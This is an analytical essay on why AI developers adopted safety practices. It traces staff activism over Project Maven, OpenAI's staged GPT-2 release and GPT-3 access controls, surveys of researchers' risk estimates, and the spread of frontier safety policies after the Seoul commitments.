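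Some critics think the members have too much at stake to be impartial. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum analysis whose figures need some caution, describes a field that depended on one donor until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This can discourage dissent. One of two scholars who wrote a paper criticising research on existential risk said in the forum post *Democratising Risk* that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. One of the disputes was whether funders in effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions. The scholar also complained that the field had adopted some ideas wholesale with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. Haas expected experts to withdraw from the debate when evidence undermined their beliefs. People whose grants and friendships depend on a belief will find that hard, although the same is true of most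 academic fields.

Safety researchers who earn high salaries from the companies aren't independent advisers to them, and Ahmed mentioned salaries of about $400,000 for alignment work at Anthropic. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, go further and argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. But working inside the companies also gave the community its influence, because employees could offer advice without waiting for an executive to ask.

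On balance, the community before 2022 met Haas's conditions on values and causal beliefs. It also met his condition on validity, though by standards that outsiders distrusted, and it had only a vague policy aim. Such a community might make a company more cautious without giving it particular rules to adopt, and OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 fits that pattern fairly well.

### Project Maven and the bargaining power of staff

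Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, was more confident that experts had organised successfully, partly because he considered a much larger group. His "AI community" includes university researchers, company engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers. He thought this group fitted Haas's definition, and he combined Haas's theory with research on how workers bargain with employers.

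Much of the activism Belfield describes consisted of statements. After a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, more than 8,000 people signed an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. Several thousand researchers signed a set of principles drawn up at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and various groups then wrote over a dozen other sets. Belfield also lists OpenAI, founded in December 2015, among the organisations that the AI community set up. This matters for the persuasion explanation because advocates who start a company don't have to persuade its managers.

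In April 2018, 50 researchers threatened to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they believed one of its centres was working with an arms company on autonomous weapons. The institute soon said it would not develop them.

The best-known protest was at Google. In March 2018 employees and the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October it dropped out of bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract.

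Neither a leap in AI capability nor an accident explains the timing of Google's decision, so advocacy was very probably necessary for it. It is less clear how the advocacy worked. Belfield defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side if it refuses to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Google's researchers had plenty of it because their skills were scarce and because Google sold to consumers, who might notice a scandal. The 3,000 signatures may have persuaded managers that military work was wrong, but they also showed how many people might resign over it.

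Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was to "vote with their feet" and refuse to work with companies whose results they disliked. A small British survey that Belfield cites suggests that about 16 per cent of AI workers had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

Employees who bargain this way can apparently stop a contract without establishing a norm that would make the next protest unnecessary. Two months after Google's announcement on Maven, its employees learned of Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and organised another letter. Two of them called protesting against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Staff at several companies also wrote letters against work for American immigration agencies, with less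 clear results.

Belfield may overstate the power of the community he described, because he belonged to it and had more successes than failures to study. He was more cautious about its future. He expected universities to train more AI specialists, which would weaken each one's bargaining position unless demand grew as fast. He also thought experts would become less influential as the terms of the debate became fixed, though sudden gains in capability might preserve their influence by raising new questions for them to answer.

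### The staged release of GPT-2

Shevlane studied three attempts to change how researchers share AI. He held 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021 and read thousands of tweets. Most of the researchers he emailed never answered, and he suspects that those who did were unusually interested in risk or publication. He did not investigate OpenAI's internal politics, so the thesis covers how the wider field reacted in much more depth than who persuaded whom inside the company.

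The first attempt began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with 345 million in BERT, a Google model from the year before. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued the story with a plausible expert, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. But it also gave the unicorns four horns, and users often needed several tries to get a good passage.

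AI researchers normally publish a finished model so that others can check it and build on it. OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2, because its staff feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. In May it said it would release larger versions gradually. Meanwhile, it watched how people used the small ones and monitored anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, to see whether anyone there planned to use GPT-2.

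The proposal came from inside OpenAI and predated GPT-2. Nearly a year before the announcement, OpenAI had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In the announcement, it called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right for GPT-2. It wanted the field to practise before models became more dangerous. This is good evidence for persuasion, because a developer that was merely reacting to a danger would have no reason to practise for a later one.

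GPT-2 was still a small capability shock, because it wrote more coherently than people expected. OpenAI would have had no reason to withhold a model that produced incoherent text. But other groups soon had similar models and several released them, so the capability alone did not determine the response. Those groups faced a somewhat different choice, because they knew that one more copy would add less danger than the first. Even so, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 seems to have required both a surprising model and an earlier belief that such models might be dangerous.

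OpenAI had no obvious large commercial motive for withholding GPT-2. It had no product in February 2019, and it later gave the full model away. A desire for publicity could explain the announcement, since a model too dangerous to publish makes a good news story, but it doesn't explain the months of monitoring and gradual release very well.

The practice had mixed success. A few research groups followed OpenAI and withheld similar models. Others undermined it by publishing theirs, and an undergraduate reproduced GPT-2. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019. The practice depended on everyone who could build such a model holding it back, and GPT-2 was cheap enough for many groups to build.

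Many researchers also disliked the idea. They thought they were well placed to study GPT-2's risks, but they got the model on the same schedule as the general public. Others believed that a scientist's responsibility ends at publication and that society decides what to do with the results. Yet one team that released a model like GPT-2 claimed that its decision reflected "emerging norms and governance processes". Shevlane calls the claim tenuous, but it is still a small sign of a new norm, because a year earlier nobody would have felt the need to justify publishing a model.

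### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was much larger and more capable than GPT-2, and training it took an estimated $5 million of computing power, so few others could copy it. By then OpenAI had changed from a non-profit into a for-profit company, and GPT-3 became its first product.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers use it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Its policy team decided what customers could do, and prohibited uses such as targeted political messaging. The team drew on early experiments, such as tests of whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, and revised the rules as it learned how people used the model. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for staff to read, so Shevlane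 thinks OpenAI was probably using other language models to monitor it.

A company can have commercial reasons to keep its model private even if it has no concern for safety. If OpenAI had released GPT-3's parameters, nobody would have had to pay OpenAI to use the model, and rivals could have studied it for free. OpenAI's decision to withhold them is therefore very weak evidence that safety advocates had persuaded anyone.

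Other parts of the arrangement are harder to attribute to revenue. Monitoring for misuse takes staff time, and a ban on political messaging turns away paying customers. Shevlane reports that such monitoring was unusual among companies selling access to AI, and that the few offering similar models probably put fewer resources into it. Those companies had the same reason to charge for access, so OpenAI's extra effort must have had another cause. OpenAI may have believed in the risk, or it may have had more to lose from a scandal because it was the best-known seller.

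OpenAI also delayed the GPT-3 paper and related work for several months before publishing them. The papers showed that developers could get impressive results by training larger models on more data. Some staff worried that this finding was the real danger, because if rivals acted on it, advanced AI would arrive sooner and the world would have less time to prepare. The delay is ambiguous evidence of concern for safety, because it also preserved the company's lead. Publishing the papers gave rivals the most valuable lesson, which served neither safety nor profit very well, so that decision is easier to interpret. Shevlane attributes it to researchers' strong incentives to publish.

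OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold GPT-3, so we can't tell from this case which was necessary. It had restricted GPT-2 before it had anything to sell, which suggests that some of its staff would have wanted limits on GPT-3 even without a commercial reason. But it dropped the limits on GPT-2 within nine months, after others had built similar models. Without the income from GPT-3, it might have done the same when a comparable model appeared.

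Shevlane found that people tended to ask first what they could control and then identify that as the source of risk, a further explanation that involves neither shocks nor persuasion. OpenAI concentrated on models partly because a large one is expensive to reproduce, while an idea spreads as soon as someone publishes it. Opponents of new rules reasoned similarly. They seldom argued that AI was harmless and usually said that control was futile. One of Shevlane's interviewees said, "Leverage in this space is being attached to a big computer." If this is right, the rising price of training made restricted access practical without anyone's beliefs having to change.

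### Impact statements at AI conferences

The third case had less to do with any particular model. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, the most prestigious conference on deep learning, required authors to add a "broader impact" statement about how their work might affect society. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists. The organisers hoped the statements would inform policymakers and make researchers think about the effects of their work.

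NeurIPS could not bind companies directly, but company researchers depended on it for recognition. Google researchers had 178 papers accepted in 2020, more than researchers at any university. The requirement protected no product and offered little financial gain, which makes the case a useful comparison with GPT-3.

The immediate effect was small. The conference accepted nearly 2,000 papers, while reviewers flagged 13 papers for ethical review and the organisers rejected four of those. Many authors protested that their work was too abstract to have consequences of its own, or that thousands of papers on similar subjects would produce thousands of similar statements. Shevlane thinks they had a point, because an AI capability usually comes from many short papers and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Most of the statements were poor, and the organisers of the 2021 conference weakened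 the requirement.

Ethical review had a firmer basis than impact statements because every paper already had to pass reviewers, who could look for one more kind of problem. A useful impact statement required authors to think seriously about an unfamiliar subject, and a rule can do little to make unwilling authors do that.

Controlled access was the most durable of the changes Shevlane studied, and it became a common way for companies to sell their best models. It was also the only one that made money for its sponsor, which suggests that persuasion can start a practice more easily than it can sustain one. But controlled access had another advantage: OpenAI could put GPT-3 behind an interface without anyone's permission, whereas the staged release of GPT-2 needed restraint from rival laboratories and the impact statements needed effort from thousands of authors.

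## What do researchers and practitioners say changes their minds and their work?

Shazeda Ahmed recalled that many sceptics suddenly became worried about AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If capability shocks generally change minds this way, surveys from before and after the release should show it. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions in the first three surveys were nearly identical.

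### Four surveys of AI researchers

Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The table shows the year by which they collectively put the chance of this at 50 per cent, and their median estimate of the risk of a disastrous outcome such as human extinction. Sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

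| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

Researchers' expected date for powerful AI moved 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. It had moved only two years in the previous six. Their median estimate of risk stayed at 5 per cent, so they apparently concluded that powerful AI would arrive sooner, but not that it would be more dangerous.

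The median risk estimate had doubled by the end of 2024, but opinion probably moved less than this suggests. The mean rose from 16.2 per cent in 2023 to 18.3 per cent in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites the 2023 figure for comparison with its own survey. Medians can jump when many people answer in round numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the 2024 question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave a risk of at least 10 per cent. If about 15 of them had chosen a lower number, the median would have fallen below 10 per cent. The question's wording also differs across the table. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* explains that the 2016 and 2022 figures are for an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with extinction as an example. The later figures are for extinction or a similarly permanent loss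 of human power.

Support for safety research grew before ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts reported that a third of respondents in both 2022 and 2023 wanted it to have "much more" priority, more than double the share in 2016. Capabilities also improved between 2016 and 2022, so the increase isn't clear evidence that persuasion worked. But ChatGPT, the best-known capability shock of the period, left the level of support almost unchanged. Support for safety research is also closer to a norm than a forecast is, because it concerns what the field ought to do.

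Researchers can support safety research without agreeing much with the AI safety community. In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent wanted more safety research, but only 46 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, compared with 83 per cent who were that concerned about the spread of false information. Support for safety research also didn't imply a preference for slower development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower pace.

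### What the surveys cannot show

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers each time, a design known as a repeated cross-section. If the median answer changes, researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have answered. The second is a real possibility here because the 2022 survey covered researchers who had published in two venues, whereas the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered six.

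Most people also ignored the invitation. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) gave the previous year's response rate as 15 per cent and argued that researchers who don't worry about AI might not have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a similar concern about bias towards alarm. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported that most of the groups they could identify had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about those groups, but nobody can check the opinions of people who never replied.

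A constant bias towards alarm would inflate every estimate but wouldn't explain why the estimates changed. However, the response rate fell between 2023 and 2024 while the median risk estimate rose. If the less worried researchers stopped answering, the median could have risen without anyone becoming more worried.

The wording of a question can change forecasts more than years of news. When the 2024 survey asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the expected date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The date for high-level machine intelligence had moved only 19 years over four surveys. A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more.

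Even a survey that followed the same people through 2023 would have trouble identifying the cause of any change, because advocacy and news about AI capabilities appeared at the same time. The advocacy that year included the Future of Life Institute's letter and a statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Surveying the same panel repeatedly, at short intervals, would help show what changes people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel that was answering questions in spring 2026 when METR published a result for a much more capable Anthropic model. Researchers could compare each member's forecasts before and after such an event, though they would need to ask about danger as well as capability.

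The most recent polls are too small to be conclusive. Cybernews, a media outlet, questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's call to slow down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that nearly 40 per cent wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. With 103 respondents, chance alone can move such a figure by about 10 percentage points either way. Opinion may well have hardened since 2024, but because the poll followed both the break-in and Amodei's essay, it can't separate their effects.

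### Testing whether arguments work

Kestin and Soares measured the effect of an argument more directly. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he presented the book's argument at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions afterward.

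Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median moved from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the effect because respondents chose between wide bands. In fact 54 people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The effect depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject:

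| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as the others did. They may have heard the arguments before, or found some of Kestin's objections convincing. The apparent reversal may also be due to chance, since there were only ten experts and two of them changed their answers.

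The study is weak evidence about persuasion in general. It had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend an evening about human extinction are unusual. Some may have felt they ought to report more concern after hearing the speaker, who also co-wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares repeated their questions only that same evening, so we don't know whether the changes lasted.

Still, the pattern across the groups is plausible. Executives and safety researchers at frontier developers have known these arguments for years, so they are more like the experts in the table than the newcomers. Advocates who repeat the case for caution might therefore persuade a journalist or a new engineer but have little effect on a chief executive, who might respond more to new evidence.

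Some advocates had reached a similar conclusion. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes their movement had made, they commonly mentioned relying too much on theoretical argument, being too insular and putting people off with strange or extreme views. Some thought calling for a pause had been unhelpful. The experts didn't reach a consensus, and the interviewer warned that the sample wasn't representative, but professional advocates have little reason to invent faults in their own methods.

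Experts may also influence one another. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts thought that if existing practices continued, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They ranked competition between developers among the most severe risks and gave developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing them. Because all participants could see the others' reasons, the study can't separate the effect of those reasons from changes people would have made anyway.

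Neither the Harvard study nor the Delphi study shows how persuasion affects AI developers' staff. Kestin and Soares asked about people's occupations but didn't identify anyone who worked for an AI company, and Saeri and colleagues reported their experts' answers only in aggregate. Researchers can reach such employees, as Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) did when they surveyed staff at AI companies, along with economists, policy researchers, forecasters and the public, but they asked about AI's effects on the American economy.

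### People who try to change the work

Changing engineers' beliefs may not change what they build. Most of the evidence comes from research on "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that practitioners had become more aware of these concerns, that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, and that companies increasingly used toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still often lacked training and support from their organisations.

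The studies are much better at describing practice than at explaining why it changed. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only two date from 2019, so there is little evidence about the level of awareness before it is supposed to have grown. Most included participants in the United States, but only nine included anyone in Asia. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, so they knew the industry well but had an employer with an interest in the findings.

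Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to use the expectation of regulation, because companies may build up staff and expertise before a law arrives. If they are right, the threat of regulation could put people inside companies who later argue for better practice. It would then be hard to tell whether persuasion or the material pressure of regulation had caused the improvement.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) gives more prominence to profit and product deadlines. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they tried to establish new practices without much formal authority.

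Ethics workers' colleagues were mostly friendly, and one interviewee, whom the study calls Kate, described people who were happy to help and wanted to take part. Yet companies often didn't act on the ethics workers' recommendations, for three reasons. Power in the companies centred on launching products, so an ethical problem that might delay a launch could go unaddressed. Companies rewarded staff for measurable results linked to revenue, and the benefit of preventing a harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up teams, so ethics workers kept losing the contacts and knowledge they relied on.

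These findings count against a simple version of the persuasion explanation, in which engineers mainly lack good arguments. Agreement among engineers seldom led to different products, because those who agreed didn't control the launch dates or the targets. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Ethics workers who objected without support from senior management took considerable personal risks, and those from marginalised backgrounds were especially exposed. This may help explain why Google's staff succeeded in opposing Project Maven, since three thousand people who sign the same letter are much harder to punish than one person who delays a launch.

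The sample is probably biased, though it's not obvious in which direction. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who took part declined to be recorded. The study may therefore be missing the companies that treat their critics worst, but people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

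### How far the evidence reaches

Very few of the people in these studies decide when a frontier developer releases a model. Most of the ethics workers dealt with ordinary software, and AI Impacts expects its surveys to under-represent frontier companies, whose researchers publish less and less at the venues it samples. This matters because the people who do make those decisions hold different views. According to Portfolio, experts on a long-running forecasting panel typically expect far less progress than the heads of leading AI laboratories do.

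The barriers may also differ at frontier developers. Ethics workers in ordinary firms complained that their leaders gave them no authority, whereas people worried about AI risk helped found some frontier developers and hold senior posts there. But delaying a launch may be more expensive for a company competing at the frontier, so a safety researcher there might get a meeting with the chief executive and still fail to get the launch delayed.

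Self-reports have a further weakness, because even people with no reason to mislead anyone may not know what changed their minds.

Interviews with insiders help only a little. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported on the project. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and safety teams were over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

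The interviews suggest that a belief in danger can lead one person to stay at an AI company and another to leave. Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, but stayed because he thought his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

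## Why did written policies on catastrophic risk spread from one company to many?

In September 2023, only one AI company had published a policy on what it would do if its models became capable of causing a catastrophe. By December 2025, twelve had. Because these frontier safety policies are public, researchers can follow their spread unusually well. Haas's theory would lead us to look for experts' ideas in the policies, and DiMaggio and Powell's for ideas from rival companies. The policies contain both, but nine of the twelve companies published theirs only after the industry had made a promise to governments.

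### The first policy

The idea for these policies came from ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a document in which a developer states what level of capability it can safely handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would cover five things: the dangerous capabilities that mark the limit, the protections needed, the tests for early warning signs, the response if protections fall behind, and ways for others to check that the developer follows the policy.

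For example, a developer might test whether its model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. If the model could, the developer would have to stop users from getting such help before releasing it, even inside the company. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from theft. If it couldn't, it would stop developing more capable models of that kind until it could.

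METR designed the policies to appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought it was too early to worry. A company that expected no dangerous models for decades could easily make these commitments because it didn't expect to have to keep them. This probably helped the idea spread, but it also makes adoption weak evidence of how worried a company was.

METR worried more that cautious developers would slow down while others rushed ahead. It therefore suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

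Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, but wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were already developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice (Anthropic, 2023). The policy's promise to pause if safety measures fell behind matches METR's design. The measures for Anthropic's existing models overlapped heavily with promises that it and six other companies had made to the White House in July. Anthropic loosely based its AI safety levels on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

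When Anthropic adopted its policy, it had not found a dangerous capability that required an immediate response. It judged that Claude 2, then its best model, posed no significant risk of catastrophe, and the policy didn't change how customers could use it. But Anthropic thought the next generation of models might need stricter measures, so rapid progress was part of the reason for the policy. Progress alone doesn't explain why Anthropic responded with a conditional promise to pause, which was probably due to the experts' influence.

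The experts also had a willing audience at Anthropic. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, said he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, written several drafts from scratch and proposed the safety levels himself. A co-founder had spent half their time on it. If this is accurate, METR did not have to win Anthropic over, so its success there is poor evidence that it could persuade a reluctant company.

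It is unclear how much the British government contributed to the spread. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* responds to a British request. In it, the company welcomed the government's support for such policies, said that all frontier developers should adopt one, and then wrote that this "motivated the publication" of its own. "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's wish for others to follow. Anthropic also had a reason to be gracious to the government, which was about to host a summit.

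### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

The British government asked developers about their policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* reports that DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI published replies. The government got these replies quickly although it had no law to enforce, but METR did not count them as detailed policies when it compared companies the following year.

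OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework used its own terms, but the Federation of American Scientists judged it structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline. It differed in tracking the risk that models would become too persuasive, which Anthropic's policy didn't mention, and in setting separate limits for release and development. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or below, but could continue developing one rated "high".

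OpenAI might have been imitating Anthropic, whose policy was three months old. It could also have learned the idea from the same experts as Anthropic, since ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, or it could have been responding to the British government, which was asking for such a document at the time. Any of these explanations would account for a similar policy at about the same date. OpenAI's new terms are slight evidence against simple imitation, although a company copying a rival would have good reason to change the names.

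Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. By then advocates were campaigning for such policies. A forum post from October 2023, *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that the campaign for a pause had no coherent policy and that readers should support these policies as a concrete first step. Others worried that companies would use them to avoid regulation or a real pause. That month METR edited its original post to clarify that it did not consider them a substitute for regulation. The dispute may have made the policies more attractive to companies, because an executive under pressure to stop could offer a moderate alternative that some critics had endorsed.

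### The promise at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a framework for severe risks. Four more joined later. METR noted that August that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies. By December 2025, according to METR, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia had also released policies.

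All twelve companies that had published frameworks were among the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is not listed as having published a framework or as a signatory that had yet to do so.

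Nine companies joined the first three in publishing policies after Seoul, and every publisher METR listed had signed the Seoul commitments. This suggests that the government request was necessary for much of the spread, at least by 2025. But companies willing to write a policy were probably also more willing to sign, and some might have written one without the request. The request was not sufficient, since eight of the twenty signatories had not fully kept the promise after at least a year and a half of public attention.

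CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI rules, suggests that the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations between governments and the companies in the weeks before the summit. Three of the signatories already had policies based on METR's idea or closely resembling it. The governments' main contribution may have been to ask the other companies to adopt a practice taken from those most interested in it.

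Companies that adopted policies later also had more guidance. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, February 2025) summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought an effective framework should contain. A company could follow such a guide without copying a rival or believing that its own models were dangerous.

### What the companies copied

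More companies adopted the general structure of these policies than their restrictions. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a process for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and only eight say when the company would halt development, which was central to METR's proposal. A company could therefore publish a policy without accepting the most demanding part of the proposal.

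Particular phrases also reappear. In its 2023 post, METR warned about "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and deal with new obstacles. Anthropic's first policy included a test for early signs of this ability, designed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. The threshold was 50 per cent success on a set of tasks. Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, later used METR's exact phrase. This is strong evidence of expert influence, because Magic was unlikely to have invented such an awkward name independently. Yet in METR's comparison of December 2025, only Magic's policy listed the danger by that name. By then, Anthropic's policy listed weapons, automated AI research and cyber operations instead.

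Thresholds for biological and other weapons offer a closer comparison. Most describe a person with limited training whom the model might help:

| Policy | Whom the model might help |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Anyone with basic training, such as an "introductory undergraduate biology course" |
| G42 | Someone "with only introductory biology experience" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees |
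| OpenAI, version 2 | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" |
| Microsoft | A "medium-skilled actor", for instance one with a scientific education |

The wording used by G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came closest to OpenAI's earlier wording, and OpenAI's later wording is close to Anthropic's. Microsoft named its four levels of risk low, medium, high and critical, as OpenAI did. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" sound like a combination of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds". Some of this similarity is probably imitation, but companies that consult the same few specialists in biological weapons will also describe the danger in similar terms.

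Other companies adopted the same kind of policy but applied it to different risks. Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and Nvidia's also includes discrimination. These harms are serious, but they are not the catastrophes for which METR designed the policies. They may be more relevant to these companies' customers, or a company may simply have wanted a document with the right title. In either case, the practice could spread without the experts' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe.

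### The race to the top

Anthropic wanted others to copy its policy. In 2023 Amodei told Britain's AI safety summit that he hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would build on one another's policies. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the company's aim as "exportable" risk governance.

By November 2026 Amodei had a more specific account of how the race works. He claims that Anthropic influences the industry by publishing safety techniques that others can use and detailed analyses of risk for the public, and by using responsible practices to attract talented people. His main evidence is that when recruits tell rival companies, at his request, that they chose Anthropic because of a practice, those companies become more interested in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process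 to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

This testimony is useful because Amodei has recruited for years and has probably heard how rivals responded. But he is also an interested party. Anthropic uses the race to the top to justify building a technology it considers dangerous, and Amodei argues that the race works best when Anthropic leads, though he acknowledges that leading also speeds up the whole field. If rivals would have adopted the same practices without Anthropic, this justification is much weaker. Amodei is also more likely to remember the times when a rival copied a practice than the times when nothing happened.

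Anthropic and its rivals have the data to test the claim. Anthropic could list the practices that candidates mentioned when they accepted offers, with the dates and the companies they turned down. Researchers could then check whether those companies adopted the practices sooner than companies that had lost few candidates to Anthropic. They would also need to check how quickly rivals adopted practices that candidates rarely mentioned. If rivals adopted these just as quickly, something other than recruitment would be responsible. Minutes from the rivals' meetings would be more useful, because "more interested" could mean anything from asking a question to adopting a new policy.

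The spread of safety policies only partly supports the claim that companies adopted them to compete for researchers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with Anthropic for researchers and were the first to follow it. But Meta and xAI compete for many of the same people, and they published policies only after the Seoul summit. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates also published policies, though they presumably lost few recruits to Anthropic.

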